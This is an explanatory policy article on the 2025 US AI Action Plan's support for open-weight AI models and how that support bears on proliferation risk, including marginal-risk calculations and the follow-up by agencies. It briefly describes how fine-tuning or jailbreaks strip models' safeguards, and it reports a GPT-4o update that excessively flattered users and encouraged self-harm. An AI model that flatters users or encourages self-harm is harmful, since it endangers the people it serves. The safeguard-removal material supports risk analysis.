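# Government promotion of open-weight AI models in the 2025 US AI Action Plan and its effect on proliferation risk

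## What open-weight models are and why their release cannot be undone

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machines and alter it. On 23 July 2025 the White House made American open-weight models a goal of federal policy in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Thirteen days later OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, and other American developers followed.

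Publishing a model's weights gives a capable tool that users control themselves to businesses, universities and governments, but also to everyone else, including people who want to do harm with it. Policy analysts use the term proliferation risk for the risk that dangerous capabilities spread to actors who could not otherwise use them. How serious this risk is for a given model depends partly on what the developer hands over when it publishes the weights and what the developer can still do afterwards.

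### What a developer publishes

A language model is a long series of calculations. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplications and additions. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the multipliers in these calculations. They start as random values. During training, the developer's computers run the model over enormous quantities of text, compare its prediction at each point with the token that actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. After training, the weights store whatever ability the model has in grammar, chemistry or programming.

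Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts worked on. The trained model is a set of files that can be copied cheaply.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is a current example of an open-weight model. It has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). At one byte per weight, they would take up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. That far exceeds the memory of an ordinary computer, so running Ergo at a useful speed requires a server full of specialised chips. Amazon's free licence lets people modify the weights and build them into commercial products, subject to an acceptable-use policy.

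Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source". In software, the term means that anyone can read the code, change it and rebuild the program. A model's equivalent of source code would include its training data and training code, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without them. Few developers publish that much. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the training-data information requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The definition also rules out restrictions on the fields in which a model can be used, which is hard to reconcile with an acceptable-use policy.

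Some models are open source in the full sense. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters less for proliferation than for science, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

People can use a closed model only through its developer's own service or through hosts that the developer has licensed. For example, customers of Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, send text to Anthropic or to a licensed host (Amazon, Google or Microsoft) and receive text back. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), TecAdmin's round-up of vendors' announcements, notes that they cannot download the model. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished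 model on new data. The customer supplies the data, and the training happens on the developer's machines, where the altered weights stay.

### What the developer can do after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this episode with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models. If a similar flaw had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

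The two kinds of developer differ in the same way across the other things a company might want to do about a model already in use:

| After release | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Can search requests to its service for signs of abuse | Has no view of what people run on their own machines |
| Stop a particular user | Can check customers' identity and ban accounts | Can invoke the licence, if it learns of the breach |
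| Correct a flaw | Replaces the model for every customer | Publishes a new version, which holders of the old one may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | Switches it off | Takes down its own download page; existing copies still work |

A closed developer can also give different users different versions of a model. Anthropic also sells the model underlying Fable 5.2 as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and restricts that version mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. A developer that publishes weights cannot restrict access in this way, because criminals can download the same file as a hospital's security team.

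Some controls remain after a model's weights are released, but they are weak. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone stored or re-uploaded. Licences are less effective. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case to argue that such terms are hard to enforce. Even identifying the model can be difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees were discussing Chinese models, but the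 same applies to American ones.

An open-weight developer therefore has to take most of the safety measures available to it before release. It can keep hazardous material out of the training data, test how the model behaves after tampering, and let a small group use the model before publishing the files. Filtering the data is attractive because its effect is carried in the weights themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues, it can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

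Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it a defining feature of the subject that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Their view deserves some weight because three of the contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has no commercial interest in exaggerating the point. A developer that waits too long deprives people of some months of use but can still publish, whereas one that publishes a dangerous model too early cannot take it back.

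The weights of closed models can also be stolen, which would give the thief everything that a download provides. Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers, though as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft.

### Why anyone who holds the weights can weaken the safeguards

Some safeguards are separate programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. A developer can publish these filters alongside the model's weights, but anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them out.

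Other safeguards are trained into the model itself. Before release, the developer fine-tunes it on examples of refusing dangerous requests until it usually refuses them. This training adjusts the model's weights, the same numbers that store its other abilities, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again with further training. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences can at most make removing them burdensome. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

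A firm can also erode a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on ordinary, harmless data. Tse and colleagues and Özcan and colleagues both report this from earlier research, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often miss the change.

It is less clear how hard it is to deliberately remove safeguards from the most advanced models. The chairmen of the two House committees, who want tighter controls on Chinese models, say it would take a few thousand dollars of computing for the newest model from Zhipu, also called Z.AI. Tse and colleagues think it is harder for the largest models, which take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and even to run, and they expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But they note that only one capable person has to do the work, because the altered version can then circulate as freely as the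 original. Recipients still need the hardware to run it, which remains a real obstacle for a model of Ergo's size but hardly one for smaller models.

Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed or removed. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get around refusals, and some research on removing safeguards by fine-tuning used closed developers' paid fine-tuning services. But a closed developer that notices the problem can patch the model, screen the data that customers submit, or end the service.

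### Why developers open models, and why they keep them closed

People usually want open weights for practical reasons that have little to do with safety. Amazon (2026), announcing Ergo, said its customers want the control that comes from running a model on their own hardware or adapting it with their own data. A hospital that runs a model on its own hardware need not send patient records to an outside company, and a ship or a remote clinic can use the model without an internet connection. Adaptation can be extensive. For example, Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its own proprietary coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

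Amazon charges $3 per million output tokens for Ergo on its own cloud and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 scores higher on all but one of the twelve benchmarks in Amazon's own comparison, but many tasks do not need the stronger model. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports a larger gap from the House committees' investigation, which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. He also notes that the committees did not work out what companies spend when they host a model themselves. Weights are free to download, but the chips that run them are not, and a firm that uses a model only occasionally may well pay less for a closed one.

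A firm that holds a model's weights also does not depend on its supplier to keep the model available. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, but may retire it after that. A firm with its own copy of Ergo can keep using it for as long as it likes, though it has no claim on the next version, which Amazon may price or license differently.

Open weights also help researchers, because some work on how models function internally requires the weights, which a closed developer's interface does not expose. Publishing them lets outsiders check a developer's claims about its model.

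Developers that keep their models closed usually do so mainly to make money. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model wants to charge for its use, and if it publishes the model, rivals can sell access without having paid to train it. Openness is easier for companies that earn their income elsewhere. Amazon, for example, rents out computers and makes the chips inside them, so it gains if people run its open-weight model, Ergo, on those computers. Even so, Wei Sun, chief analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, considers lasting revenue from open models uncertain, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026).

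Closed developers also want to hinder distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Keeping a model closed does not prevent this. The House committees write that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. But a closed developer can look for such accounts and shut them down, whereas a competitor with the weights can generate as much output as its hardware allows, or skip distillation and build on the model directly.

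The remaining reason is safety, and how much it matters depends on how capable the model is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. The decision becomes harder as capabilities rise, because a developer has to judge before release what strangers might do with the model for years afterwards.

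### Two kinds of danger, and the question about the plan

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use a model to cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or developing a biological weapon. Open weights directly affect this risk because someone who intends harm can remove the safeguards and use the model without the developer seeing.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can stop it. Whether open weights make it worse is disputed, and Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights have this effect.

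Neither danger is in itself an argument against the White House's endorsement of open-weight models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing strong models before July 2025, and American companies had their own commercial reasons to publish. A new release adds risk only to the extent that it goes beyond what people could already obtain, an addition researchers call marginal risk. The endorsement's effect on proliferation therefore depends on whether it led to releases that would not otherwise have happened, and whether those releases gave dangerous capabilities to people who could not have got them elsewhere.

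## What the July 2025 plan said and what agencies did about it

The plan began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, which gave officials 180 days to write a strategy for American leadership in AI. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the plan to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was serving as both Secretary of State and national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter. The White House had also asked the public for proposals. OpenAI was among those that responded, and R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* reports more than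 10,000 comments in total.

Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

The plan is not a law, and it lists its more than 90 measures as "Recommended Policy Actions". Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, which agencies must follow, but none was about open models. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America’s Path to Global AI Leadership* (2025), they covered exports of American AI, permits for data centres, and ideological bias in the models that the government buys. The open-weight section could therefore take effect only if agencies acted on it with their existing powers and budgets, or if it encouraged developers.

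### The case for open models

The section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" is roughly 400 words long in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in an online archive of AI laws and policies. About half of the section explains why open models are valuable.

America's AI Action Plan first argues that open models help startups, which can adapt them without depending on a closed provider. Cursor's coding model is evidence of this benefit, but its developer, Anysphere, built it on a Chinese model. Startups can get this flexibility from any good open model, so the argument supports open models in general more than American ones.

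The plan also cites the value of open models to businesses and governments with sensitive data that they cannot send to closed vendors. However, FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed out that the plan does not encourage federal agencies to use open models themselves. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had suggested in 2023 that the government could use its purchasing rules to create a market for open-source technology. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies defended the omission, telling FedScoop that proprietary software suits many government tasks and that the plan was the wrong place to be prescriptive. Still, a commitment to buy would have given developers revenue, which the rest of the plan's section on open models does not offer.

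According to the plan, academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. This argument fully supports only open-source models, although the plan's heading also covers open-weight ones.

Only the last reason calls for American models specifically. The Action Plan says that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and that they therefore have "geostrategic value". It calls for the leading ones to be "founded on American values". The plan does not explain how a standard turns into influence, but Daniel Castro, a technology-policy analyst who welcomed it, told FedScoop that open releases speed up the adoption of American tools abroad, which puts the United States in a position to shape how other countries develop AI.

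This argument is in tension with the plan's section on international policy, which aims to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Adversaries can download open-weight models too. The two aims are compatible if American companies publish models that adversaries could match anyway and keep the most capable ones closed, but the plan does not make that distinction.

The AI Action Plan says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that the government should create "a supportive environment" for open models. The government would not press companies to publish their models and did not intend to prevent them from doing so. The plan named no safety condition that a release would have to meet. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb observed that the plan did not address the risk that bad actors would get easier access to sophisticated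 models, for example to help them build weapons.

### The five recommended actions

The rest of the section recommends five actions:

1. **Improve the financial market for computing power.** Cloud companies often rent out large numbers of chips only on long contracts, which most universities and many startups cannot afford. The authors wanted something closer to a commodity market, where a buyer can pay the going price for immediate use (a spot market) or fix the price of a later purchase (a forward market). A small developer might then be able to train a model that it could not otherwise have trained. It could keep that model closed, however, and a company that already owns data centres would gain little.
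2. **Give researchers more access to companies' computing, models, data and software.** This would happen through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research. More academics could then study open models or train small ones of their own.
3. **Build a lasting organisation to run NAIRR.** A university that wants to maintain an open model for years needs to know that the computing will still be there.
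4. **Publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan.** OSTP would write it to guide federal spending on AI research. It could steer grants towards open models, which would matter a great deal to a non-profit developer and very little to OpenAI or Amazon.
5. **Hold meetings to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.** The job fell to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Wider use helps a developer that earns money from hosting, chips or support, but does less for one that sells access to its models.

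The five actions mostly help people who use or study open models, and developers too small to afford computing power. None of them pays or requires a company to publish a model, or provides for testing models before release. They also do not address large companies' concerns that publishing a model would reduce sales and help rivals.

### Testing and biosecurity elsewhere in the plan

The AI Action Plan addressed dangerous capabilities separately, in its part on international diplomacy and security. It warned that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluate frontier systems for these risks in partnership with their developers.

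The plan's evaluation recommendation applies to an open-weight model only if the model counts as a frontier system, a term the plan does not define, and its developer agrees to take part. The plan does not call for evaluation before release or specify what should happen if a model does badly. Timing matters much more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a bad result after release can only serve as a warning.

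The Action Plan's reason for testing frontier models also overlooks the publication of weights. The plan argues that because American companies lead the field, the risks in their frontier models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will have in the near future. Testing would therefore give the government some time to prepare. But if a company publishes a frontier model's weights, adversaries have the model the same day.

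A separate recommendation is for CAISI to examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, other security flaws and foreign influence. These systems include Chinese open-weight models, which American companies use widely. But the recommendation mainly concerns the danger to people who rely on such models, and only indirectly what a malicious user could do with them.

In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models before release, but the White House has left open-weight models out of it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

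The AI Action Plan's biosecurity measures target a physical step that comes after any advice from a model. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus may need to order custom DNA or RNA from a company that makes it. The plan recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences and verify who their customers are. It called for the government to enforce this requirement rather than continue to rely on institutions' own assurances. It also proposed a system for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

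Such checks work equally well whether a would-be attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook, so they are the part of the plan best suited to a world with open weights. But the funding condition covers only institutions that take federal money, and a person working outside them could look for a supplier with weaker checks. Screening also does nothing to prevent cyberattacks.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

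Agencies' early follow-up to the plan mostly concerned areas other than open-weight models. In January 2026, *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) grouped the major steps agencies had taken since July into procurement, regulation, standards and agencies' own AI strategies. One of those steps involved model weights but did little to promote open models. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, told agencies to avoid requirements that would compel a vendor to disclose a model's weights.

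The new research and development plan was late. Cleary Gottlieb had noted in August 2025 that the White House gave no date for it. In July 2026 OSTP published a long report on science policy, *Science: A New Golden Age*, and a memorandum on research priorities for the 2028 budget, but neither is the plan. On 20 August 2026, Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported that OSTP had yet to publish an AI plan it was due to produce, probably the same one. Her article was about the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which names 15 critical technology areas. AI and autonomy is one of them, but open-weight AI is not among its 12 subfields, and Stan found no mention of open weights anywhere in the document. The omission is only weak evidence of fading interest, since the strategy deals mainly with military and security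 needs and describes its lists as incomplete.

NAIRR continued, though apparently still as a pilot, since *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* used that word in July 2026 to describe the agency's investments in it. In August NSF announced a related $100 million programme, which will initially support up to ten regional hubs that provide computing for researchers and students. NSF will fund coordination, training and curriculum development, while universities, states, companies and charities pool resources for the computing itself. NSF presented the hubs as a response to the OSTP science report.

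Funding for such programmes is uncertain. Trump's 2027 budget request would cut NSF by more than half, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?*. Congress decides the final budget, but a cut of that size would make it hard to sustain NAIRR.

The hubs would allocate computing to researchers, whereas the plan described spot and forward markets for it. Direct funding for models matters more for proliferation than whether those markets develop or NTIA's meetings win over small firms, because neither measure gives a large developer much reason to publish its models. The government did fund one developer of open models directly, through a research programme outside the five actions.

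### The grant to Ai2

On 14 August 2025, three weeks after the plan came out, Ai2 (2025) announced $152 million in support for its open models. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit laboratory in Seattle whose models are fully open source. NSF is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes Nvidia's share as "technology, resources, and expertise", so it is not simply cash. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the project, since people who run open models need chips.

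The plan probably did not bring about the partnership, which Kratsios said "puts the Action Plan to work". *NSF OMAI*, Ai2's web page for the project, gives the award number as 2413244. NSF numbers normally begin with the last two digits of the fiscal year in which a proposal arrived, which would place this one between October 2023 and September 2024, under President Biden. A project with five institutions and a budget of this size would also have been very hard to propose, review and approve in the three weeks between the plan and the announcement. The plan may have helped the award survive the change of government or sped up the final decision.

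The headline figure of $152 million also overstates how much federal money had been committed. NSF's award, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, runs from 15 August 2025 to 31 July 2030. By June 2026 NSF had formally committed $18.1 million of its $75 million. The full $152 million is about $30 million a year over five years, a small fraction of what it costs to train one leading model.

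Ai2 has kept publishing models, releasing its Olmo 3 language models in November 2025, Molmo 2, which analyses images and video, in December, and a set of coding agents in January 2026. Olmo Hybrid, published in March 2026, has 7 billion weights, less than 1% as many as Amazon's Ergo. Models of this size are cheap to run and useful to researchers, but they are unlikely to provide dangerous capabilities that people could not find elsewhere.

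Microsoft also hired Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Hanna Hajishirzi, one of the leaders of the NSF project, that month, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. The article links the departures to Ai2's main private funder, a foundation that prefers applied AI to building expensive general models. Ai2 was still publishing fully open releases on 30 November 2026, but the federal grant had not protected it from the cost pressures that lead other developers to keep their models closed.

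### A government-backed open-weight model

Genesis-Science-1 is the closest the government has come to commissioning an open-weight model. The Energy Department and the American company Arcee AI (2026) announced it on 23 July 2026, exactly a year after the plan. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI that Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Arcee will train the model and find the computing power for it. The department's national laboratories will supply scientific material, design evaluations and check the results. The first areas of work include materials science, energy systems and updating old supercomputer code.

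As a precaution, the department will review its material before Arcee can use it, which limits what every copy of the model can learn from government data, including copies downloaded once the weights are public. Arcee also plans to run the model inside a controlled system that keeps records and has people approve decisions about safety and security. That system will protect the laboratories that use it, but it will not apply to people who download the weights.

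By July 2026, a year after the plan, the administration was considering further steps. That month the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem". Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* reported that companies including Reflection AI, an American startup, had pitched the White House on a new framework for open models, which set off rumours of an executive order.

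## How the added risk of a release, and of a policy, is measured

The plan's effect on proliferation risk depends on the marginal risk of each release and on how much the plan contributed to that release. Simple formulas for these two quantities show what an analyst would have to estimate.

### The risk that one release adds

Let B stand for the baseline: all the models and other tools already available when a developer publishes a new model, m. Let R(B) be the harm that misuse would cause on average over a fixed period, such as two years, if people had only the baseline to work with. The marginal risk of the new model is the difference it makes:

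> marginal risk of m = R(B with m) − R(B)

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies this comparison to open-weight models. The added risk is zero if the model lets nobody do anything new, and negative if it helps defenders more than attackers. A positive added risk does not settle whether a developer should publish the model, because the calculation leaves out the benefits.

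Nobody can calculate R(B) for something like a biological attack. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so absolute estimates have little evidence behind them. Researchers can more easily measure a model's uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the baseline tools alone. But uplift is only a stand-in for added harm, since a person who gets better answers may still lack a laboratory, money or the will to act.

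### The risk that a policy adds

For a policy, each release counts only to the extent that the policy made it more likely:

> effect of the plan = the sum, over all models m, of (probability that m comes out with the plan − probability that it comes out without the plan) × marginal risk of m

A dangerous model adds nothing to this sum if the company would certainly have published it anyway, and neither does a harmless model, even one the government commissioned.

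As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the baseline risk over two years is 100 units of harm, and that three American developers are considering publishing models that do not overlap in what they make possible.

| Model | Probability of release with the plan | Probability without the plan | Marginal risk (units) | Plan's contribution (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's model | 95% | 90% | 12 | 0.6 |
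| Startup's model | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| University's small model | 90% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

With the plan in place, the three models together add an average of 12.6 units of risk, of which the plan accounts for 1.2, or about a tenth. The plan influenced the university most, but this did not change the risk. The large company accounts for as much of the plan's added risk as the startup does, even though the plan barely influenced it, because its model is six times as dangerous as the startup's.

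The total depends heavily on how likely each release would have been without the plan, which nobody can observe. If the large company had been only 50% likely to publish without the plan, its contribution would rise from 0.6 to 5.4 units and the total to 6.

A policy may also change only the date of a release. In that case the added risk lasts for the months between the actual release and the one that would have happened anyway:

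> effect of the plan = months by which it brings the release forward × marginal risk per month

Suppose the large company was certain to publish, and the plan made it do so four months early. Its model's 12 units, spread evenly over 24 months, are 0.5 a month, so the plan adds 2 units. If a Chinese company published an equally useful model one month after the American release, the American model would add almost nothing from then on, and the effect would shrink to about 0.5 units. The count therefore stops when the model would have come out anyway or when someone else publishes an equivalent, whichever is earlier.

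This version can understate the effect, because other developers may build on the early model and release their own models sooner. The calculation should then include those releases too.

### What belongs in the baseline

The quickest way to estimate marginal risk is to check whether a new model scores higher on benchmarks than the best one already available. This comparison can overstate or understate the risk, because a given attacker may not be able to use the best available model.

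The baseline depends partly on the hardware a person has. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model by their resources, into ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a model developer's. A model with a trillion weights is part of the baseline for a well-funded organisation but hardly for a person with a laptop. A small model with a middling score can therefore add risk from the person with the laptop and none from the organisation. A lower price can also add risk for crimes that depend on volume. If a new model writes fraudulent emails no better than an existing one but at a tenth of the cost, a criminal can send far more of them for the same money.

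The added risk of a release also depends on how easily the model can be adapted for harm. In a fair comparison, evaluators remove the safeguards from both the new model and the baseline models and train them all for harm. Two models with equal scores can still differ in ease of adaptation if one comes with better fine-tuning tools, or if its developer filtered hazardous material out of the training data.

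Trust and familiarity also affect which models people use. Williams and colleagues note that bad actors may not know which model would help them most and may settle for a better-known one. A release from OpenAI or Amazon could therefore add some risk even if a less famous model already offered the same abilities. Familiarity also helps defenders, because a security team that will not run a Chinese model may run an American one.

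The baseline should also include closed models, but only to the extent that attackers can get past their safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those safeguards hold. But if they hold even partly, an open-weight model that is no more capable than a closed one may still add substantial risk.

Finally, Williams and colleagues think a second risky model would probably give some extra help to someone who already has one, because the two may have different strengths. Evaluators would therefore have to do more than compare a new model with the best one in the baseline. They would also have to consider what an attacker could do by combining the new model with the others.

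### The argument from marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues used marginal risk to argue that the evidence against open models was weaker than many people supposed. Their 25 authors included employees of Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta, which host or publish open models, though most worked at universities and non-profit organisations. The argument has five premises:

1. The harms that people fear from open models already happen, or could happen, without them. Information about dangerous pathogens, for example, is available on the internet.
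2. Society already has defences, many of which work whether or not the attacker used AI. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message regardless of who or what wrote it.
3. An open model therefore adds risk only if it makes harm easier than existing tools do, or if it overwhelms existing defences.
4. Defenders can respond with new measures, some of which use open models.
5. For most kinds of misuse, published research had not shown that open models add risk once these points are taken into account.

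The conclusion was that, in most areas, researchers could not yet say how much risk open models add. The first three premises are hard to dispute because they mostly define what it means for a release to make a difference. The disagreement is about defence and evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues drew up a checklist for studies of misuse. A study should identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state its assumptions. They applied the checklist to seven studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete.

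They also applied the method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, attackers already had free tools, and defenders could use the same technology to search their own software. They judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop and simpler AI tools had long made such images possible, but people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and others without any expertise could then use the result. Some of these models ran on a phone, so stopping their spread was no longer feasible. The second case shows that the method does not automatically favour openness.

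The argument is less reliable for models developed after the paper came out in February 2024. Its low estimate of the added risk from vulnerability searches assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The method also covers only known kinds of harm, as the paper acknowledges.

When evidence is lacking, a developer might release a model unless someone shows that it adds risk, or withhold it until tests suggest that it does not. Kapoor and colleagues did not claim that unproven risk meant no risk. But the choice matters more with open weights, because the clearest evidence of harm would come from real misuse, and by then nobody could withdraw the model.

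### How small steps add up

The main objection to marginal risk, raised by Bengio and colleagues, is that small increases over a series of releases can compound into a large increase in total risk, even if each release looks acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to a baseline that includes the riskiest AI models already available, so every release that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

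Suppose that a government allows any release that adds no more than 5 units of risk, and that total risk is 100 units before any release. Model A would raise it to 104, B to 108, C to 112 and D to 116, and each model can do everything that the weaker ones can. The table shows the marginal risk of each model when developers release them in different orders.

| Order of release | A | B | C | D | Total increase |
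|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| B, D, A, C | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If the developers release the models from weakest to strongest, all four pass the limit and risk rises by 16 units in total. If D's developer goes first, the government blocks D because it would add the same 16 units. But the developer only has to wait until A, B and C are out. D then adds 4 units and passes, even though the model is the same and the total risk still rises by 16 units.

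The order of release also determines who appears responsible. When an American and a Chinese model are equally capable, whichever comes first accounts for the whole increase in risk, and the second adds little or nothing. If both companies were certain to publish, each could truthfully say that its release made no lasting difference. Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each employer can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

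Meta's February 2025 safety framework placed a model in the highest risk category only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this rule could exclude two equally dangerous models from the category, each because the other existed.

Overlap between models also affects the formula for the plan. Suppose the plan causes two identical releases, either of which would add 10 units of risk on its own. Together they also add 10. If each is measured with the other already available, the sum is zero, and if each is measured against the original baseline, the sum is 20. To get the correct total, an analyst has to add the first model to the baseline before measuring the second, or compare the total risk expected with the plan and without it.

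The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that making marginal risk an institutional standard justifies unacceptable risk-taking. Williams and colleagues add that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people. These are good reasons not to treat a low marginal risk as permission to publish, but they are weaker objections to using marginal risk to estimate what a policy changed, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

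### Fixed baselines and fixed thresholds

One reply to the accumulation problem is that defences improve between releases. Suppose that in the example they remove 3 units of risk after each of the first three releases. If developers publish A, B, C and D in turn, risk ends at 107 without ever going higher. If D comes out first, risk jumps to 116 and falls to 107 only after the same three rounds of improvement. Gradual release therefore keeps peak risk lower by giving defenders time to prepare, and a policy that hastens a release shortens that time. But the reply holds only if defences nearly keep pace with the risk that releases add. Tse and colleagues treat a society's resilience as one factor in how capable an open model can safely be, so the acceptable level of capability can differ between countries and change over time.

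Another reply is to keep the baseline fixed, for instance by comparing every model with the technology of 2023. In the example, B would then add 8 units and fail the test regardless of what had been released before it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used, and recommends that developers state which one they use. European transport regulation has long used a stricter relative rule, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones, so small increases in risk cannot accumulate.

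A fixed capability threshold does not rely on the comparison, so the order of release does not matter. A company or government decides in advance not to publish a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, unless adequate safeguards are in place. For open weights, those safeguards must survive deliberate tampering. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes such thresholds as a common feature of its members' safety frameworks.

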